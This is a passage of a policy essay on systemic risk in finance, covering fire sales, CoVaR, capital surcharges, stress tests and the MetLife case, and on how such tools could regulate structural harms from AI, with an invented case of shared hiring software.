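Selling is the prudent choice for each bank whatever the others do, just as deploying an agent was the profitable choice in the sales-agent model. But all ten banks are still below 5 per cent, so they have to sell again. A second round of sales leaves them with almost no capital and a third makes them insolvent, although the original loss was only 1 per cent.

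A regulator could stop this by letting the banks stay below 5 per cent for a while, or by making them raise new capital instead of selling assets. An official responsible for only one bank would have little reason to try either, because selling makes that bank safer.

Something similar happened in Britain in September 2022. Many pension funds had used borrowed money to increase their holdings of government bonds. When bond prices fell sharply, their lenders demanded more security. The funds sold bonds to raise the cash, which pushed prices down further. The Bank of England ended the spiral by buying £19.3 billion of bonds in just over two weeks.

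### Supervising the whole system

In a speech in 2000, Andrew Crockett, the head of the Bank for International Settlements, compared the financial system to a portfolio in which each financial institution is one investment. Supervisors traditionally looked at each institution separately, and he wanted them to look at the performance of the whole portfolio as well. Financial rules aimed at the stability of the whole system are called macroprudential regulation.

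His colleague Claudio Borio set out the differences in a 2003 paper. Traditional supervision protects a bank's depositors and takes market prices as given, whereas macroprudential regulation protects the wider economy and assumes that prices depend partly on what banks do. Macroprudential regulators therefore set standards by starting from the losses the whole system can bear and working back to each bank's share.

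Borio also distinguished how risk is spread across firms at one moment from how it builds up over time. A regulator may need to restrain one unusually dangerous bank, or all banks at once during a boom.

### CoVaR

To charge a bank for the risk it adds to the system, a regulator has to measure that risk. The economists Tobias Adrian and Markus Brunnermeier proposed a measure called CoVaR in 2008 and published the final version in 2016. It extends value at risk (VaR), the loss that a firm stays within for a chosen share of the time, such as 95 per cent of weeks. If X<sub>i</sub> is firm i's weekly loss, then:

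Pr(X<sub>i</sub> ≤ VaR<sub>i</sub>) = 95%

CoVaR is the value at risk of the whole system when firm i is in a particular state. If X<sub>S</sub> is the system's loss, then in weeks when firm i's loss is at its own VaR:

Pr(X<sub>S</sub> ≤ CoVaR<sub>i</sub><sup>bad</sup> | X<sub>i</sub> = VaR<sub>i</sub>) = 95%

The same calculation for weeks when firm i has its median result gives CoVaR<sub>i</sub><sup>normal</sup>. The difference is the firm's contribution:

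ΔCoVaR<sub>i</sub> = CoVaR<sub>i</sub><sup>bad</sup> − CoVaR<sub>i</sub><sup>normal</sup>

The table compares two invented banks.

| | Bank A | Bank B |
|---|---|---|
| The bank's own VaR | $2bn | $2bn |
| System's VaR in the bank's normal weeks | $20bn | $20bn |
| System's VaR in the bank's bad weeks | $50bn | $25bn |
| ΔCoVaR | $30bn | $5bn |

A supervisor who looked only at each bank's own losses would treat the two banks alike, even though Bank A's ΔCoVaR is six times the other's. Adrian and Brunnermeier found that a real institution's VaR is a poor guide to its ΔCoVaR.

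CoVaR doesn't show cause and effect. Bank A's bad weeks may coincide with the system's because it drags other banks down, or only because it owns the same bonds. If Bank A split into ten small banks with identical holdings, their bad weeks would coincide and each would have a ΔCoVaR of $30 billion. A regulator using ΔCoVaR could still see the danger, but one relying on size alone would miss it. The ten figures add up to $300 billion, however, because they count the same risk ten times, so the regulator couldn't use them to divide a bill among the banks. Charging all 100 sales-agent firms for the harm added by the hundredth had the same defect.

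Estimates of CoVaR usually rely on share prices, and crises are rare, so there is little data on the weeks that matter most. *The Optimal Use of AI in Financial Regulation* instead trains an AI model on data about nearly $40 trillion in assets held by investment funds and other non-bank institutions. The model predicts how these institutions will trade, including in crises, and it outperforms existing measures of the risk from single institutions.

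### Surcharges and buffers

Regulators use a simpler score for the largest international banks. The Basel Committee, where national supervisors agree on common standards, gives equal weight to five categories: size, links with other financial firms, how hard the bank's services would be to replace, complexity and cross-border business. A bank's score in each category is roughly its share of the total for a large sample of banks, with 100 points for each percentage point.

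Suppose a bank's shares are 3 per cent for size, 2 for links, 4 for services, 2.5 for complexity and 3.5 for cross-border business. The average is 3 per cent, or 300 points. A bank with 130 to 229 points needs extra capital worth 1 per cent of its risk-weighted assets (its assets adjusted for risk). The surcharge rises to 1.5 per cent at 230 points, 2 per cent at 330 and 2.5 per cent at 430, and it can go higher. If the bank in this example has $1 trillion of risk-weighted assets, it needs an extra $15 billion of capital. It would need another $5 billion if its score rose to 330, which gives it a reason to stay smaller and simpler.

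Some banks have reduced their scores by shrinking temporarily around the end of the year, when supervisors measured them. A more basic weakness is that the score measures shares, so it would not change if every bank in the sample doubled in size.

A bank that is not on the global list can still endanger others. Silicon Valley Bank was not on the list when it failed in March 2023, yet American authorities protected all its deposits because they feared that panic would spread to other banks.

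The countercyclical buffer deals with risk that builds up over time. Regulators require banks to hold extra capital in a boom and let them use it in a crisis. Under the Basel Committee's guide, regulators compare the ratio of a country's total private borrowing to its national income with that ratio's long-run trend. The buffer starts when the ratio is 2 percentage points above trend and rises linearly to 2.5 per cent of risk-weighted assets at 10 points. Regulators can depart from the guide.

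In the ten-bank example, suppose a regulator had required an extra 1 per cent during the boom, so that each bank had $6 billion of capital. After the bonds fell in value, the regulator could have dropped the extra requirement. All ten banks would still have met the 5 per cent rule, and none would have had to sell.

The Bank of England cut its buffer from 1 per cent to zero in March 2020 so that banks could keep lending during the pandemic. The Federal Reserve, the US central bank, had no buffer to release because it had kept its buffer at zero throughout the preceding expansion. Regulators find it hard to raise the buffer during an expansion because doing so imposes a cost on banks when nothing seems wrong.

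### Stress tests and trading halts

In a stress test, a regulator estimates whether each bank has enough capital to survive a hypothetical severe recession. The Federal Reserve uses the results to set capital requirements. In September 2026, its board voted 6–1 to seek public comment on the scenarios and models every year and to average the results over two years (Campbell 2026, *Fed finalizes stress test reforms, takes comment on scenarios*). For example, a bank whose projected losses were 4 per cent one year and 2 per cent the next would have a requirement based on 3 per cent.

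Publishing the details of a bank stress test makes the test easier to challenge and correct. It also lets banks prepare for the same scenario with the same methods, which could make them more alike. The Federal Reserve used to cite this danger, which it called "model monoculture", as a reason for keeping the details private.

A test of each bank's capital can also miss the effect of all the banks selling at once. In 2023 and 2024 the Bank of England ran a system-wide exercise with about 50 firms, including hedge funds and pension schemes that it doesn't supervise. It described a market shock and asked the firms how they would respond. It then worked out how their combined responses would change prices and the supply of credit, and asked again. Some funds had planned to borrow from banks that did not intend to lend to them, which neither side could have discovered by testing only itself.

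A trading halt is meant to interrupt a spiral of selling that has already begun. In the United States, trading in shares stops for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 falls 7 per cent in a day, and again at 13 per cent. At 20 per cent, the market closes until the next day. These halts took effect four times in March 2020. During the flash crash of 2010, a five-second pause in trading one futures contract gave buyers time to return, and prices began to recover.

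Trading halts can also make a panic worse. In January 2016 China introduced a 15-minute halt if the market fell 5 per cent and a closure for the rest of the day if it fell 7 per cent. Investors who feared being unable to sell later hurried to sell before the market reached those limits, and it closed early on two of the first four trading days. The regulator suspended the scheme that week.

### MetLife's challenge

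Some financial firms outside banking can also endanger the system. After the 2008 crisis, the US Congress created the Financial Stability Oversight Council (FSOC), a group of regulators led by the treasury secretary. FSOC can designate such a firm for stricter supervision by the Federal Reserve. In December 2014, it voted 9–1 to designate the insurer MetLife, after holding 12 meetings with the company and receiving more than 21,000 pages of evidence from it.

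MetLife sued, and in March 2016 a federal judge, Rosemary Collyer, rescinded the designation. In *MetLife, Inc. v. Financial Stability Oversight Council* (Collyer, 2016), she faulted the council for not assessing how likely MetLife was to get into financial distress, not estimating the losses that would follow, and refusing to consider what designation would cost the company.

MetLife wanted the council to subtract $48.7 billion of collateral, which its creditors could keep if MetLife failed to pay. The council refused, reasoning that creditors, like the ten banks with their bonds, would sell the collateral and drive down prices. This argument was sensible, but the council weakened it by estimating neither the creditors' losses nor the fall in prices. Collyer wrote that "a summary of exposures and assets is not a prediction."

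Her ruling did not establish that every regulator must calculate the probability of a crisis, because she relied on the council's own 2012 guidance. The council had said there that it would assess a company's vulnerability, then dropped that step without admitting the change. Her objection about costs was broader. It came from a 2015 Supreme Court decision on power plants, and she noted MetLife's argument that billions of dollars in new costs could weaken the company.

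The government appealed, arguing in its *Brief for Appellant* (2016) that the law allows for the uncertainty of financial crises. The Constitutional Accountability Center (2017) supported the government, arguing that the council was right to consider the effects of distress at MetLife rather than the likelihood of that distress. But the government dropped the appeal in January 2018, so no higher court ruled on the dispute.

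The Financial Stability Oversight Council (FSOC) had designated four firms, and all four were free of the extra supervision that comes with designation by the end of 2018, according to the Congressional Research Service. It has designated none since. Its rules have changed with each administration. In 2023 it removed the requirement to assess a firm's likelihood of distress, and in March 2026 it proposed to restore it, along with a cost-benefit analysis, according to the law firm Orrick (2026). Public Citizen's *Comment to FSOC*, written with two other groups, objects that the proposal would make dangerous firms harder to designate.

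A body regulating structural hazards from AI could face the same kind of lawsuit. It should avoid promising estimates it cannot make, and should work out how much good a rule has to do to be worth its cost. If designation costs $500 million a year and the firm's collapse would cost the economy $500 billion, designation pays for itself once it reduces the yearly chance of collapse by 0.1 percentage points. The regulator would still need evidence that designation reduces the chance by that much, but would not need to know whether the chance was originally 1 per cent or 3 per cent.

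The legal test in the MetLife case is also limited because it concerns a company in distress, while an AI company may do structural harm when its business is thriving. Congress gave the council a second test, which the council did not use against MetLife. Under that test, a firm's size, concentration or mix of activities can justify designation even if the firm is not in distress. A law on AI would need something closer to the second test.

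### AI as a concern for financial regulators

Financial authorities have begun to treat AI as a possible threat to stability. In April 2025 the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee warned that a weakness in widely used models could lead many firms to misjudge the same risks. Trading programs could also take similar positions and sell at the same time in a crisis. They might learn that market stress is profitable and act in ways that make it more likely, without anyone intending this.

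The Financial Stability Board (FSB), which coordinates national financial authorities, named similar dangers in 2024: reliance on outside suppliers, markets that move together, cyberattacks and badly managed models. In October 2025 it examined how authorities could monitor them.

In June 2026, the FSB's *Sound Practices for Responsible Adoption of Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026) proposed 12 non-binding practices for financial institutions. According to Regulation Tomorrow's *FSB consults on sound practices for responsible adoption of AI* (2026), the practices cover a firm's governance and each stage of developing and using AI. Such advice can make each firm safer without making the system safer. If every bank carefully compared AI suppliers and chose the most reliable one, they would all depend on the same company.

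By August Andrew Bailey, chair of the FSB and governor of the Bank of England, was more concerned about cyberattacks. He told the G20's finance ministers and central bankers that frontier AI might change "the speed, scale and economics of cyber risk" (Randall, 2026, *Global finance leaders warned that AI poses systemic risk to markets*). The FSB wants coordinated arrangements for releasing the most advanced models and better plans for recovering when many institutions go down at once. Bailey also warned that concentrated investment in AI companies could cause large losses even if the technology worked well.

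Regulators in Europe can already examine some of the suppliers that banks share. Since January 2025, the Digital Operational Resilience Act has let EU financial authorities oversee technology companies that they consider critical to finance. In November 2025 they named the first 19, including Amazon's, Google's and Microsoft's cloud businesses, but no specialist AI developer. The authorities can inspect these companies and recommend changes. As a last resort, national regulators can make banks stop using a supplier.

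British rules for critical suppliers also took effect in January 2025. A year later the Treasury had not designated any companies, and a parliamentary committee urged it to act by the end of 2026. The committee also wanted stress tests for shocks that AI might cause.

American policy is looser. The Financial Stability Oversight Council (FSOC) has an AI working group and had held four roundtables with the Treasury by July 2026, according to the U.S. Treasury's *READOUT* (2026). At one in May, participants asked for principles-based rules that do not single out particular technologies (FSOC, 2026). Current federal guidance on how banks should manage their models leaves out generative and agentic AI. Better Markets (2026), a group that campaigns for stricter financial regulation, wants both to be covered. It also warns that reliance on a few dominant models could produce herd-like behaviour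 that amplifies shocks.

### AI outside finance

Lenny Mendonca and Martin Baily, writing on interest.co.nz, compare today's AI industry with finance before 2008. A few companies dominate the AI industry, they depend heavily on one another, and no regulator has a complete picture. The comparison is a good reason to collect more information, but it does not by itself show which financial rules would work for AI.

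One proposal for regulating AI is to copy the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private body that writes and enforces rules for American brokers under government supervision. Lawfare describes reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent helped draft a plan for a frontier AI regulator on this model. Graham Steele, a former Treasury official, thinks self-regulation could be part of AI regulation but never all of it. Steele (2026), in *Financial Crises Teach Us That AI Self-Regulation Must Not Replace a Broader...*, also warns against locking in a system that favours a few existing companies at the public's expense.

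History supports his doubts about relying on such a body alone. The Cato Institute recounts how gaps in self-regulation led Congress to give the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the government's market regulator, much more power in 1975. A body of AI developers could at least bind all its members, so that a careful company would not lose business to a careless one. Government supervision might also reduce the antitrust problem, as it did in 1975, when the Supreme Court allowed stock exchanges to set fixed commission rates because the SEC oversaw them. But developers have little reason to write rules for harms that fall on outsiders, such as job applicants and office workers.

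A more basic objection to borrowing from finance is that AI has no common unit like capital. A dollar of capital absorbs a dollar of loss whether the loss comes from bad mortgages or fraud, but nobody can say how many missed tumours are as bad as one newcomer's failure to find a first job. Legislators have used the number of computing operations needed to train a model to decide which models to regulate, but that number does not measure how many people use a model or what for.

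This is a strong objection to capital requirements for structural hazards. If the vendors of the sales agents held another $200 million, office workers would still spend the same hours reading messages. But capital could help with accidents. The $1 billion vendor behind the 100 power-grid agents would not pay $2 million a year to repair their shared flaw, because it could not lose more than it was worth. If a regulator made it hold more than $2 billion of capital, its expected loss from the 0.1 per cent yearly chance of disaster would exceed $2 million a year, and removing the flaw would be worthwhile.

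The objection is weaker against scores, because banks' scores also combine measures with no common unit, such as payments and cross-border loans. A health ministry could score a diagnostic model by the share of the country's hospitals that use it, the share of all scans it analyses and how hard it would be to replace. If the score passed a limit, the vendor might have to try each update at a few hospitals before sending it to the rest. Somebody would have to choose the weights, as the Basel Committee did when it weighted its categories equally.

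Scores of this kind are better for finding dependence on one supplier than for finding harm that grows with total use. If every writing-tool vendor tripled the number of job applications its customers sent, no vendor's share would change, so a labour ministry would also have to watch the number of applications per vacancy.

CoVaR would be harder to adapt because banks have daily market prices, whereas hospitals might discover a model's errors months later and record them in different ways. With enough comparable records, a ministry could calculate how much worse errors across all hospitals become when one vendor's model performs unusually badly for a month. But a new version of the model might make the old records useless.

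System-wide stress tests don't need a common unit. Suppose the 50 hospitals that share a diagnostic model each use it for 200 scans a day, and the health ministry asks what they would do if the vendor withdrew it overnight. Every hospital plans to send its scans to the same outside firm, which can take an extra 1,000 a day. The plan would work if only one hospital used it, but all 50 together would send 10,000 scans a day. The ministry could tell the hospitals this and ask them to plan again.

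The hospitals could also build up spare capacity, much as banks build up capital in a boom. The more scans a hospital gave to AI, the more practice it could give its doctors in reading scans unaided. This would cost money in years when the model worked well, and a hospital under pressure to save money would be tempted to stop. If a rule required all hospitals to continue, none could gain an advantage by stopping first.

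Trading halts would suit AI agents that interact quickly and do work that can safely wait. An online marketplace could pause automated purchases for ten minutes if prices moved too far, but pausing a hospital's diagnostic model could delay urgent treatment. A halt would do nothing about harms that develop slowly, such as the extra applications on Freelancer.com, which built up over a few years.

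## Choosing a remedy and checking that it works

Most remedies, like trading halts, suit only some kinds of harm. The table matches the main remedies to four kinds of harm and gives the condition each remedy needs to work.

| Kind of harm | Remedy | Condition it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Independent accidents | Testing and licensing | The tests resemble real use, and somebody can refuse the system |
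| Independent accidents | Liability | Victims can trace the harm to a defendant who can pay |
| Correlated failure | Diversity requirements | The alternatives make different mistakes |
| Correlated failure | Resilience, such as spare capacity | The fallback still works when every user needs it at once |
| Accumulated harm | Levy on each use | An authority can count uses and roughly price the harm from one more |
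| Accumulated harm | Cap on total use | An authority can count uses and knows roughly where the harm becomes serious |
| Race between competitors | Coordinated limits | The limits bind nearly every rival, and breaches are visible |

Levies and caps both require a count of uses, so a duty to report that count usually has to come first. Coordinated limits are legally safest when a government imposes them, because an agreement among rivals may break antitrust law.

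A diversity requirement can fail even when everyone obeys it. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) simulates a job market in which language models rank applicants and each firm interviews its top quarter. Far more applicants got no interview when all the firms used one model than when each firm picked a model at random. When the firms used various models from the same company, only slightly more applicants got no interview than with random picks. A rule that measured diversity by the number of suppliers could therefore achieve little, because two suppliers might resell the same model and another might sell several different ones.

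### A levy or a cap

With a levy, a regulator sets the price of each use and companies decide how many uses are worth it, while with a cap the regulator sets the total. A regulator with full information could get the same result either way. In the sales-agent model, she could issue 25 permits or charge about $990,000 per agent, and 25 firms would deploy. But in that model, a slightly wrong levy would badly miss the target, because all 100 firms would deploy at $950,000 and none would at $1 million.

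Weitzman, in *Prices vs. Quantities* (1974), worked out which instrument does less damage when a regulator misjudges what it costs companies to cut back. Let c be how steeply the cost of each further cut rises, b how steeply the benefit of each further cut falls, and σ² the variance of the regulator's error about the cost. The expected advantage of a levy over a cap is then approximately:

σ²(c − b) / 2c²

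A levy is better if c is larger than b, and a cap is better if b is larger.

Suppose a labour ministry wants fewer AI-written job applications. It expects that giving up one more application will cost applicants nothing at first, and $1 more for every million cut per month. It expects the six-millionth cut to save employers $6, so it plans to cut 6 million a month, using either a levy of $6 per application or a cap. If giving up each application turns out to cost $2 more than expected, applicants will cut only 4 million under the levy but will have to cut all 6 million under the cap.

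| | Every cut saves $6 | The saving falls by $3 with each million cut |
|---|---|---|
| Best cut, given the true cost | 4 million | 5.5 million |
| Monthly loss from using the levy | 0 | $4.5 million |
| Monthly loss from using the cap | $2 million | $0.5 million |

If each extra application takes an employer the same few minutes, the first column applies and the ministry should choose a levy. The second column is closer to a case with a threshold. Weitzman's example is the amount of pollution that just makes a river unfit for swimming, and an inbox that becomes unusable with the sixty-first sales agent is similar. Near such a threshold, a regulator must not let the total drift.

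A levy also has an advantage when there are many independent users, because those who can cut back cheaply will cut the most. Tradable permits share this advantage. Ease of measurement may matter more than either consideration. Weitzman notes that it is hard to measure how much pollution seeps from an open-pit mine but fairly easy to check whether the mine has installed the right equipment. A ministry would have the same trouble counting letters that applicants write on their own computers, so it might do better to limit how many applications each person can send through a job site.

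The formula assumes that regulators can assign a probability to each possible error. Hill (2024) highlights this assumption in *Prices vs quantities under severe uncertainty*. It is doubtful even for climate policy, and more so for an AI tool released last year. Without those probabilities, a ministry can still ask whether a threshold is nearby. It can also revise its decision often, since the choice matters less the faster regulators can correct a mistake.

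### An invented case: two suppliers of hiring software

The region, companies and figures in this case are invented. Ninety of the region's 100 large employers screen job applicants with a model from one of two suppliers, A and B, which have 45 clients each. Every year, 100,000 people each apply to ten of these employers. The models reject 40 per cent of applications, and no recruiter reads the rejected ones. Both models have passed an audit for accuracy and bias.

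The labour ministry links the employers' records and finds that the tools rejected 4,000 people at all ten employers. If the ten decisions had been independent, the number would have been about ten.

Real data show a similar pattern. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* analyses 4.2 million applications to 156 employers, using data from pymetrics, a supplier whose models assess people by how they play online games. The models recommended against 42 per cent of applications, which the paper treats as rejection. Among people who applied for four jobs, 10 per cent got no recommendation, whereas independent decisions at the average rate would have given about 3 per cent. Among those who applied for ten, the figure was 4 per cent, but this estimate is much less certain because only 522 people did so.

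The researchers compared this with an earlier experiment in which economists sent 83,000 fictitious applications to 108 large American companies. Rejections in that experiment were about as scattered as would be expected by chance. However, the economists had designed their applicants to be equally appealing, which weakens the comparison. Real applicants differ in ability, so even independent recruiters would often reject the same people. The researchers acknowledge that they had no separate measure of applicants' quality.

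**Estimating the harm.** The ministry in the invented case therefore checks quality itself. It picks 200 of the 4,000 at random and mixes their files with those of people the tools passed. Recruiters review the files without knowing which are which, and would interview 60 of the 200. That suggests about 1,200 suitable people whom no employer considered, with a margin of error from 950 to 1,450. Records from before the tools arrived show 200 such people a year, so the increase is about 1,000.

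This part of the harm is a structural hazard. It occurs even when both tools work and everyone follows the rules, and no employer could do much about it alone. But the records also show two ordinary problems.

One is a careless warehouse company that gave Supplier A the profiles of 50 good workers, nearly all from the region's ethnic majority, to train its model. The model passes 60 per cent of majority applicants and 30 per cent of minority applicants. The company gets 2,000 minority applicants a year, and 600 more of them would pass at the majority's rate.

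The other is the risk of a bad update. Supplier A sends each new version to all its clients at once. The ministry puts the chance at 5 per cent a year that an update will wrongly reject a tenth of good applications for a month before anyone notices. Supplier A's tool normally passes 25,000 applications a month, so such a failure would wrongly reject 2,500 of them. With a 5 per cent chance each year, that averages 125 a year.

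| Part of the harm | Kind | Estimate | Who could prevent it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suitable people rejected everywhere | Structural hazard | 1,000 more people a year than before | A body that can bind most employers or both suppliers |
| The warehouse company's biased model | Accident | 600 applications a year | The company |
| A bad update | Correlated failure | 2,500 applications at once; 125 a year on average | Supplier A |

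Hedden and Raghavan deny that a shared tool leaves more people without work. If the number of jobs is fixed, the tool changes who gets them, and someone else fills each job that an excluded person missed. This is a serious objection to counting all 1,000 people as a loss.

Some loss remains if the same total unemployment does more damage when fewer people bear it. Suppose lasting harm to a person's earnings rises with the square of the time out of work, from $200 for one month to $1,800 for three and $7,200 for six. If 1,000 people are each out of work for an extra six months, they lose $7.2 million. If the same 6,000 months are spread evenly over 2,000 people, each is out of work for three months and together they lose $3.6 million. Concentrating the unemployment on half as many people therefore adds $3.6 million to the loss. If the harm rose only in proportion to time, the total loss would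 be the same in both cases.

**The matter of concern and the limit.** The ministry decides to protect a suitable applicant's chance of being considered by at least one recruiter. Total unemployment would be a poor choice because a recession would affect it and the tools may not. The ministry sets the limit at 500 people a year, or 0.5 per cent of applicants, which is a political choice. This limit allows more exclusion than human recruiters used to cause, and it is far enough below 1,200 for a sample to show whether the region has met it.

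The ministry requires recruiters to read a random 10 per cent of the applications that the tools reject, rather than imposing a levy on rejections or limiting each supplier's market share. A levy would encourage employers to pass more people without reading their applications, and a limit on market share might just bring in more suppliers with similar models. Kathleen Creel, a co-author of the pymetrics study, has also argued for randomness in screening, as Hedden and Raghavan note.

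A suitable person whom the tools reject ten times would still have a 35 per cent chance (0.9<sup>10</sup>) of being overlooked, so the number overlooked would fall from 1,200 to about 420. If only one employer adopted the practice, it would reach about 13 of the 1,200, so a voluntary scheme would achieve little.

Recruiters would have to read 40,000 more applications a year, which would cost $200,000 at six minutes each and $50 an hour. If one in five of the 780 suitable people they find gets a job, spreading unemployment more widely would save about $560,000. The rule is worth its cost on these figures, but it would not be if the lasting harm rose only in proportion to time out of work and the new hires were no better than the people they replaced.

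Every supplier that handles more than 5 per cent of the applications has the duty to select them. This threshold resembles the test in the Delimitis case, where European judges looked for breweries that contributed significantly to closing the market. The accidents need separate remedies. The warehouse company must retrain its model and reconsider the people it turned down, who may also have discrimination claims. Supplier A must try each update at a few employers first and keep the old version ready.

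**Checking after two years.** The ministry publishes its tests before the rule starts, so that nobody can choose a flattering measure later.

| Figure | At the start | Success | Failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suitable people whom no recruiter considered, per year | 1,200 | Below 500 | Above 900 |
| Jobs per 100 suitable people found by the second reading | None yet | 20 or more | Below 5 |
| Share of those overlooked who were also overlooked the year before | 40% | Below 20% | 40% or more |
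| Extra reading time per year | 0 | About 4,000 hours | Above 8,000 hours |

The measures include a count of jobs because, as Hedden and Raghavan argue, a recruiter's attention is worth little to someone who never gets hired. The share of people overlooked twice is a test of their claim that a decent shared model need not exclude the same people year after year, because it should respond to new qualifications and experience.

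Recruiters might also click through the extra applications without reading them, so the suppliers mix these, unmarked, with the applications that the tools passed. The ministry starts the rule a year earlier in half of the region's occupations than in the other half. If the figures improve equally in both halves during that year, something other than the rule is probably responsible. The rule expires if it fails.

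### Two ways to misread the case

A regulator can find the 1,200 people only through linked records, because Supplier A does not know whom Supplier B rejected and neither audit tracks people from one employer to the next. A regulator who relied on the audits alone could renew both suppliers' approval and close the file without finding these people, even if every statement in the audits were true.

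The opposite mistake is to blame "the system" for everything in the file. The warehouse company would welcome the explanation that its 600 rejections result from how the whole region hires, because it could then wait years for a general reform instead of correcting its model next week.

Combining the records can even hide such a company. Suppose Supplier A's tool screens 50,000 applications from minority applicants and passes 57 per cent of those sent to employers other than the warehouse company. Its overall pass rate is then 56 per cent for minority applicants, compared with 60 per cent for majority applicants. The ratio of the two rates is 0.93, well above the 0.8 below which American regulators suspect discrimination, but at the warehouse company alone the ratio is 0.5.

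Something similar happened in the pymetrics data. Across all jobs, the models recommended 52.5 per cent of Black applicants and 58.3 per cent of white applicants, a ratio of 0.90. When the researchers tested each position separately, they found a significant disparity against Black applicants in 10.6 per cent of them. Those positions received 26 per cent of Black applicants' applications. New York City's guidance on auditing hiring tools appears to let auditors merge data from several employers, which would hide these disparities.

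The ministry therefore has to group the same records both by applicant, to find people who are rejected everywhere they apply, and by employer and position, to find careless companies.

### Objections to regulating the total

A law that told an agency to prevent "structural harm from AI" would leave companies guessing what they had to do, so the law should be narrower. Employers in the invented region, for example, can check whether recruiters have read the required 10 per cent. Legislators should approve the limit of 500 themselves, since no expert can derive it from the data.

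Critics also worry about how officials will use their discretion. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI risks require extraordinary government intervention* (2026), Kapoor and Narayanan call an intervention extraordinary when it acts on anticipated harm, restricts people who are not directly responsible, and bypasses the normal lawmaking process. They warn that officials' demands will keep growing unless supporters of such interventions say in advance where they would stop. The American government once restricted exports of encryption software and opened a criminal investigation of a programmer who had released some. It later relaxed those controls, and encryption became the basis of online banking.

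The second-reading rule has one of the three features, because it burdens employers who have done nothing wrong individually, as any rule against a structural hazard will. But it responds to harm that the ministry has already measured, and it goes through the legislature. It also has an expiry date, so officials will have to justify it again.

Regulation can prevent benefits as well as harm. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, mention resistance to self-driving cars, which they say are safer than human drivers, and bans on AI legal advice. Shared hiring tools may have benefits too, since Hedden and Raghavan point out that discrimination could be easier to find and correct when one ranking determines the outcome than when the rankings of many algorithms interact. A regulator should therefore count the lost benefits. She cannot count benefits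 that nobody has thought of yet, which is a reason to prefer rules that leave a technology in use.

Forecasts are a weaker basis for regulation than measurements. MetLife escaped designation partly because regulators had not estimated the losses they feared, and the Dutch nitrogen programme collapsed because officials relied on reductions that had not happened. A rule that applies once a measured total passes a limit does not require regulators to forecast when the total will reach it. Such a rule does not work for harm that is irreversible by the time anyone can measure it. A government may then have to act on a forecast, but it can start with measures that are cheap and easy to undo.

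### Resilience and institutional reform

Kapoor and colleagues prioritise defences that do not depend on controlling the models, because they expect AI to keep improving quickly and capable models to remain widely available. They call resilience the most neglected of these defences and say it "must become central". They also expect the speed of human and organisational change to determine how fast AI transforms society, and they want institutions to reform instead of treating their present arrangements as fixed. For example, AI may speed up drug discovery while clinical trials still take years, so they would ask how to make the trials faster and more efficient.

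In their Knight First Amendment Institute essay, Kapoor and Narayanan define resilience as a system's capacity to withstand harm and adapt to it. Their main evidence comes from computer security. When worms began to spread across the internet, companies paid people to report flaws, improved browsers and operating systems, and repaired software faster, rather than restricting access to computers. Kapoor and Narayanan admit that the transition was painful and that teenagers could for a time bring down major websites. But they argue that restricting access to advanced AI would help for only a few months, until similar models became widely available, whereas better defences help wherever an attack comes from.

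This is a strong argument about misuse, the essay's main subject, and it also applies well to correlated failure. A hospital whose doctors can still read scans unaided is protected against a faulty model, a bankrupt supplier and a cyberattack, without anyone having to predict which will come first. In the hiring case, better support for the long-term unemployed would help even if the ministry had misjudged why employers rejected them.

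Remedies for accumulated harm are harder to judge, because they can reduce the harm without removing the incentive that causes it. Suppose the 100 firms in the sales-agent model buy filters that halve the time staff lose to messages. The total harm falls from $200 million to $100 million, and the firms' combined loss of $100 million disappears. But every firm still deploys an agent, because its own share of the harm is even smaller than before. With the filters and a cap of 50 agents, the firms would together gain $25 million. If the agents responded to the filters by sending twice as many messages, the filters alone would not reduce the harm.

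Resilience can limit the damage if a developer in a race makes a mistake, but it does not remove the pressure to race either. Goemans and colleagues, most of whom work at Google DeepMind, give resilience a smaller role than Kapoor and colleagues do, treating it as a complement to oversight of AI systems, companies and agents.

The case for institutional reform is stronger for structural hazards than its proponents' examples suggest. The ministry in the hiring case could do nothing until it could link 90 employers' records, protect applicants' privacy and revise a rule that failed. Few labour ministries can do all of that now. According to Kapoor and Narayanan, governments neglect this kind of work because it needs legislation, money and cooperation among many agencies, while the executive alone can issue an order aimed at a few AI companies. A government can start building the records and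 the spare capacity, which both take years, before it knows whether a levy or a cap would be better.
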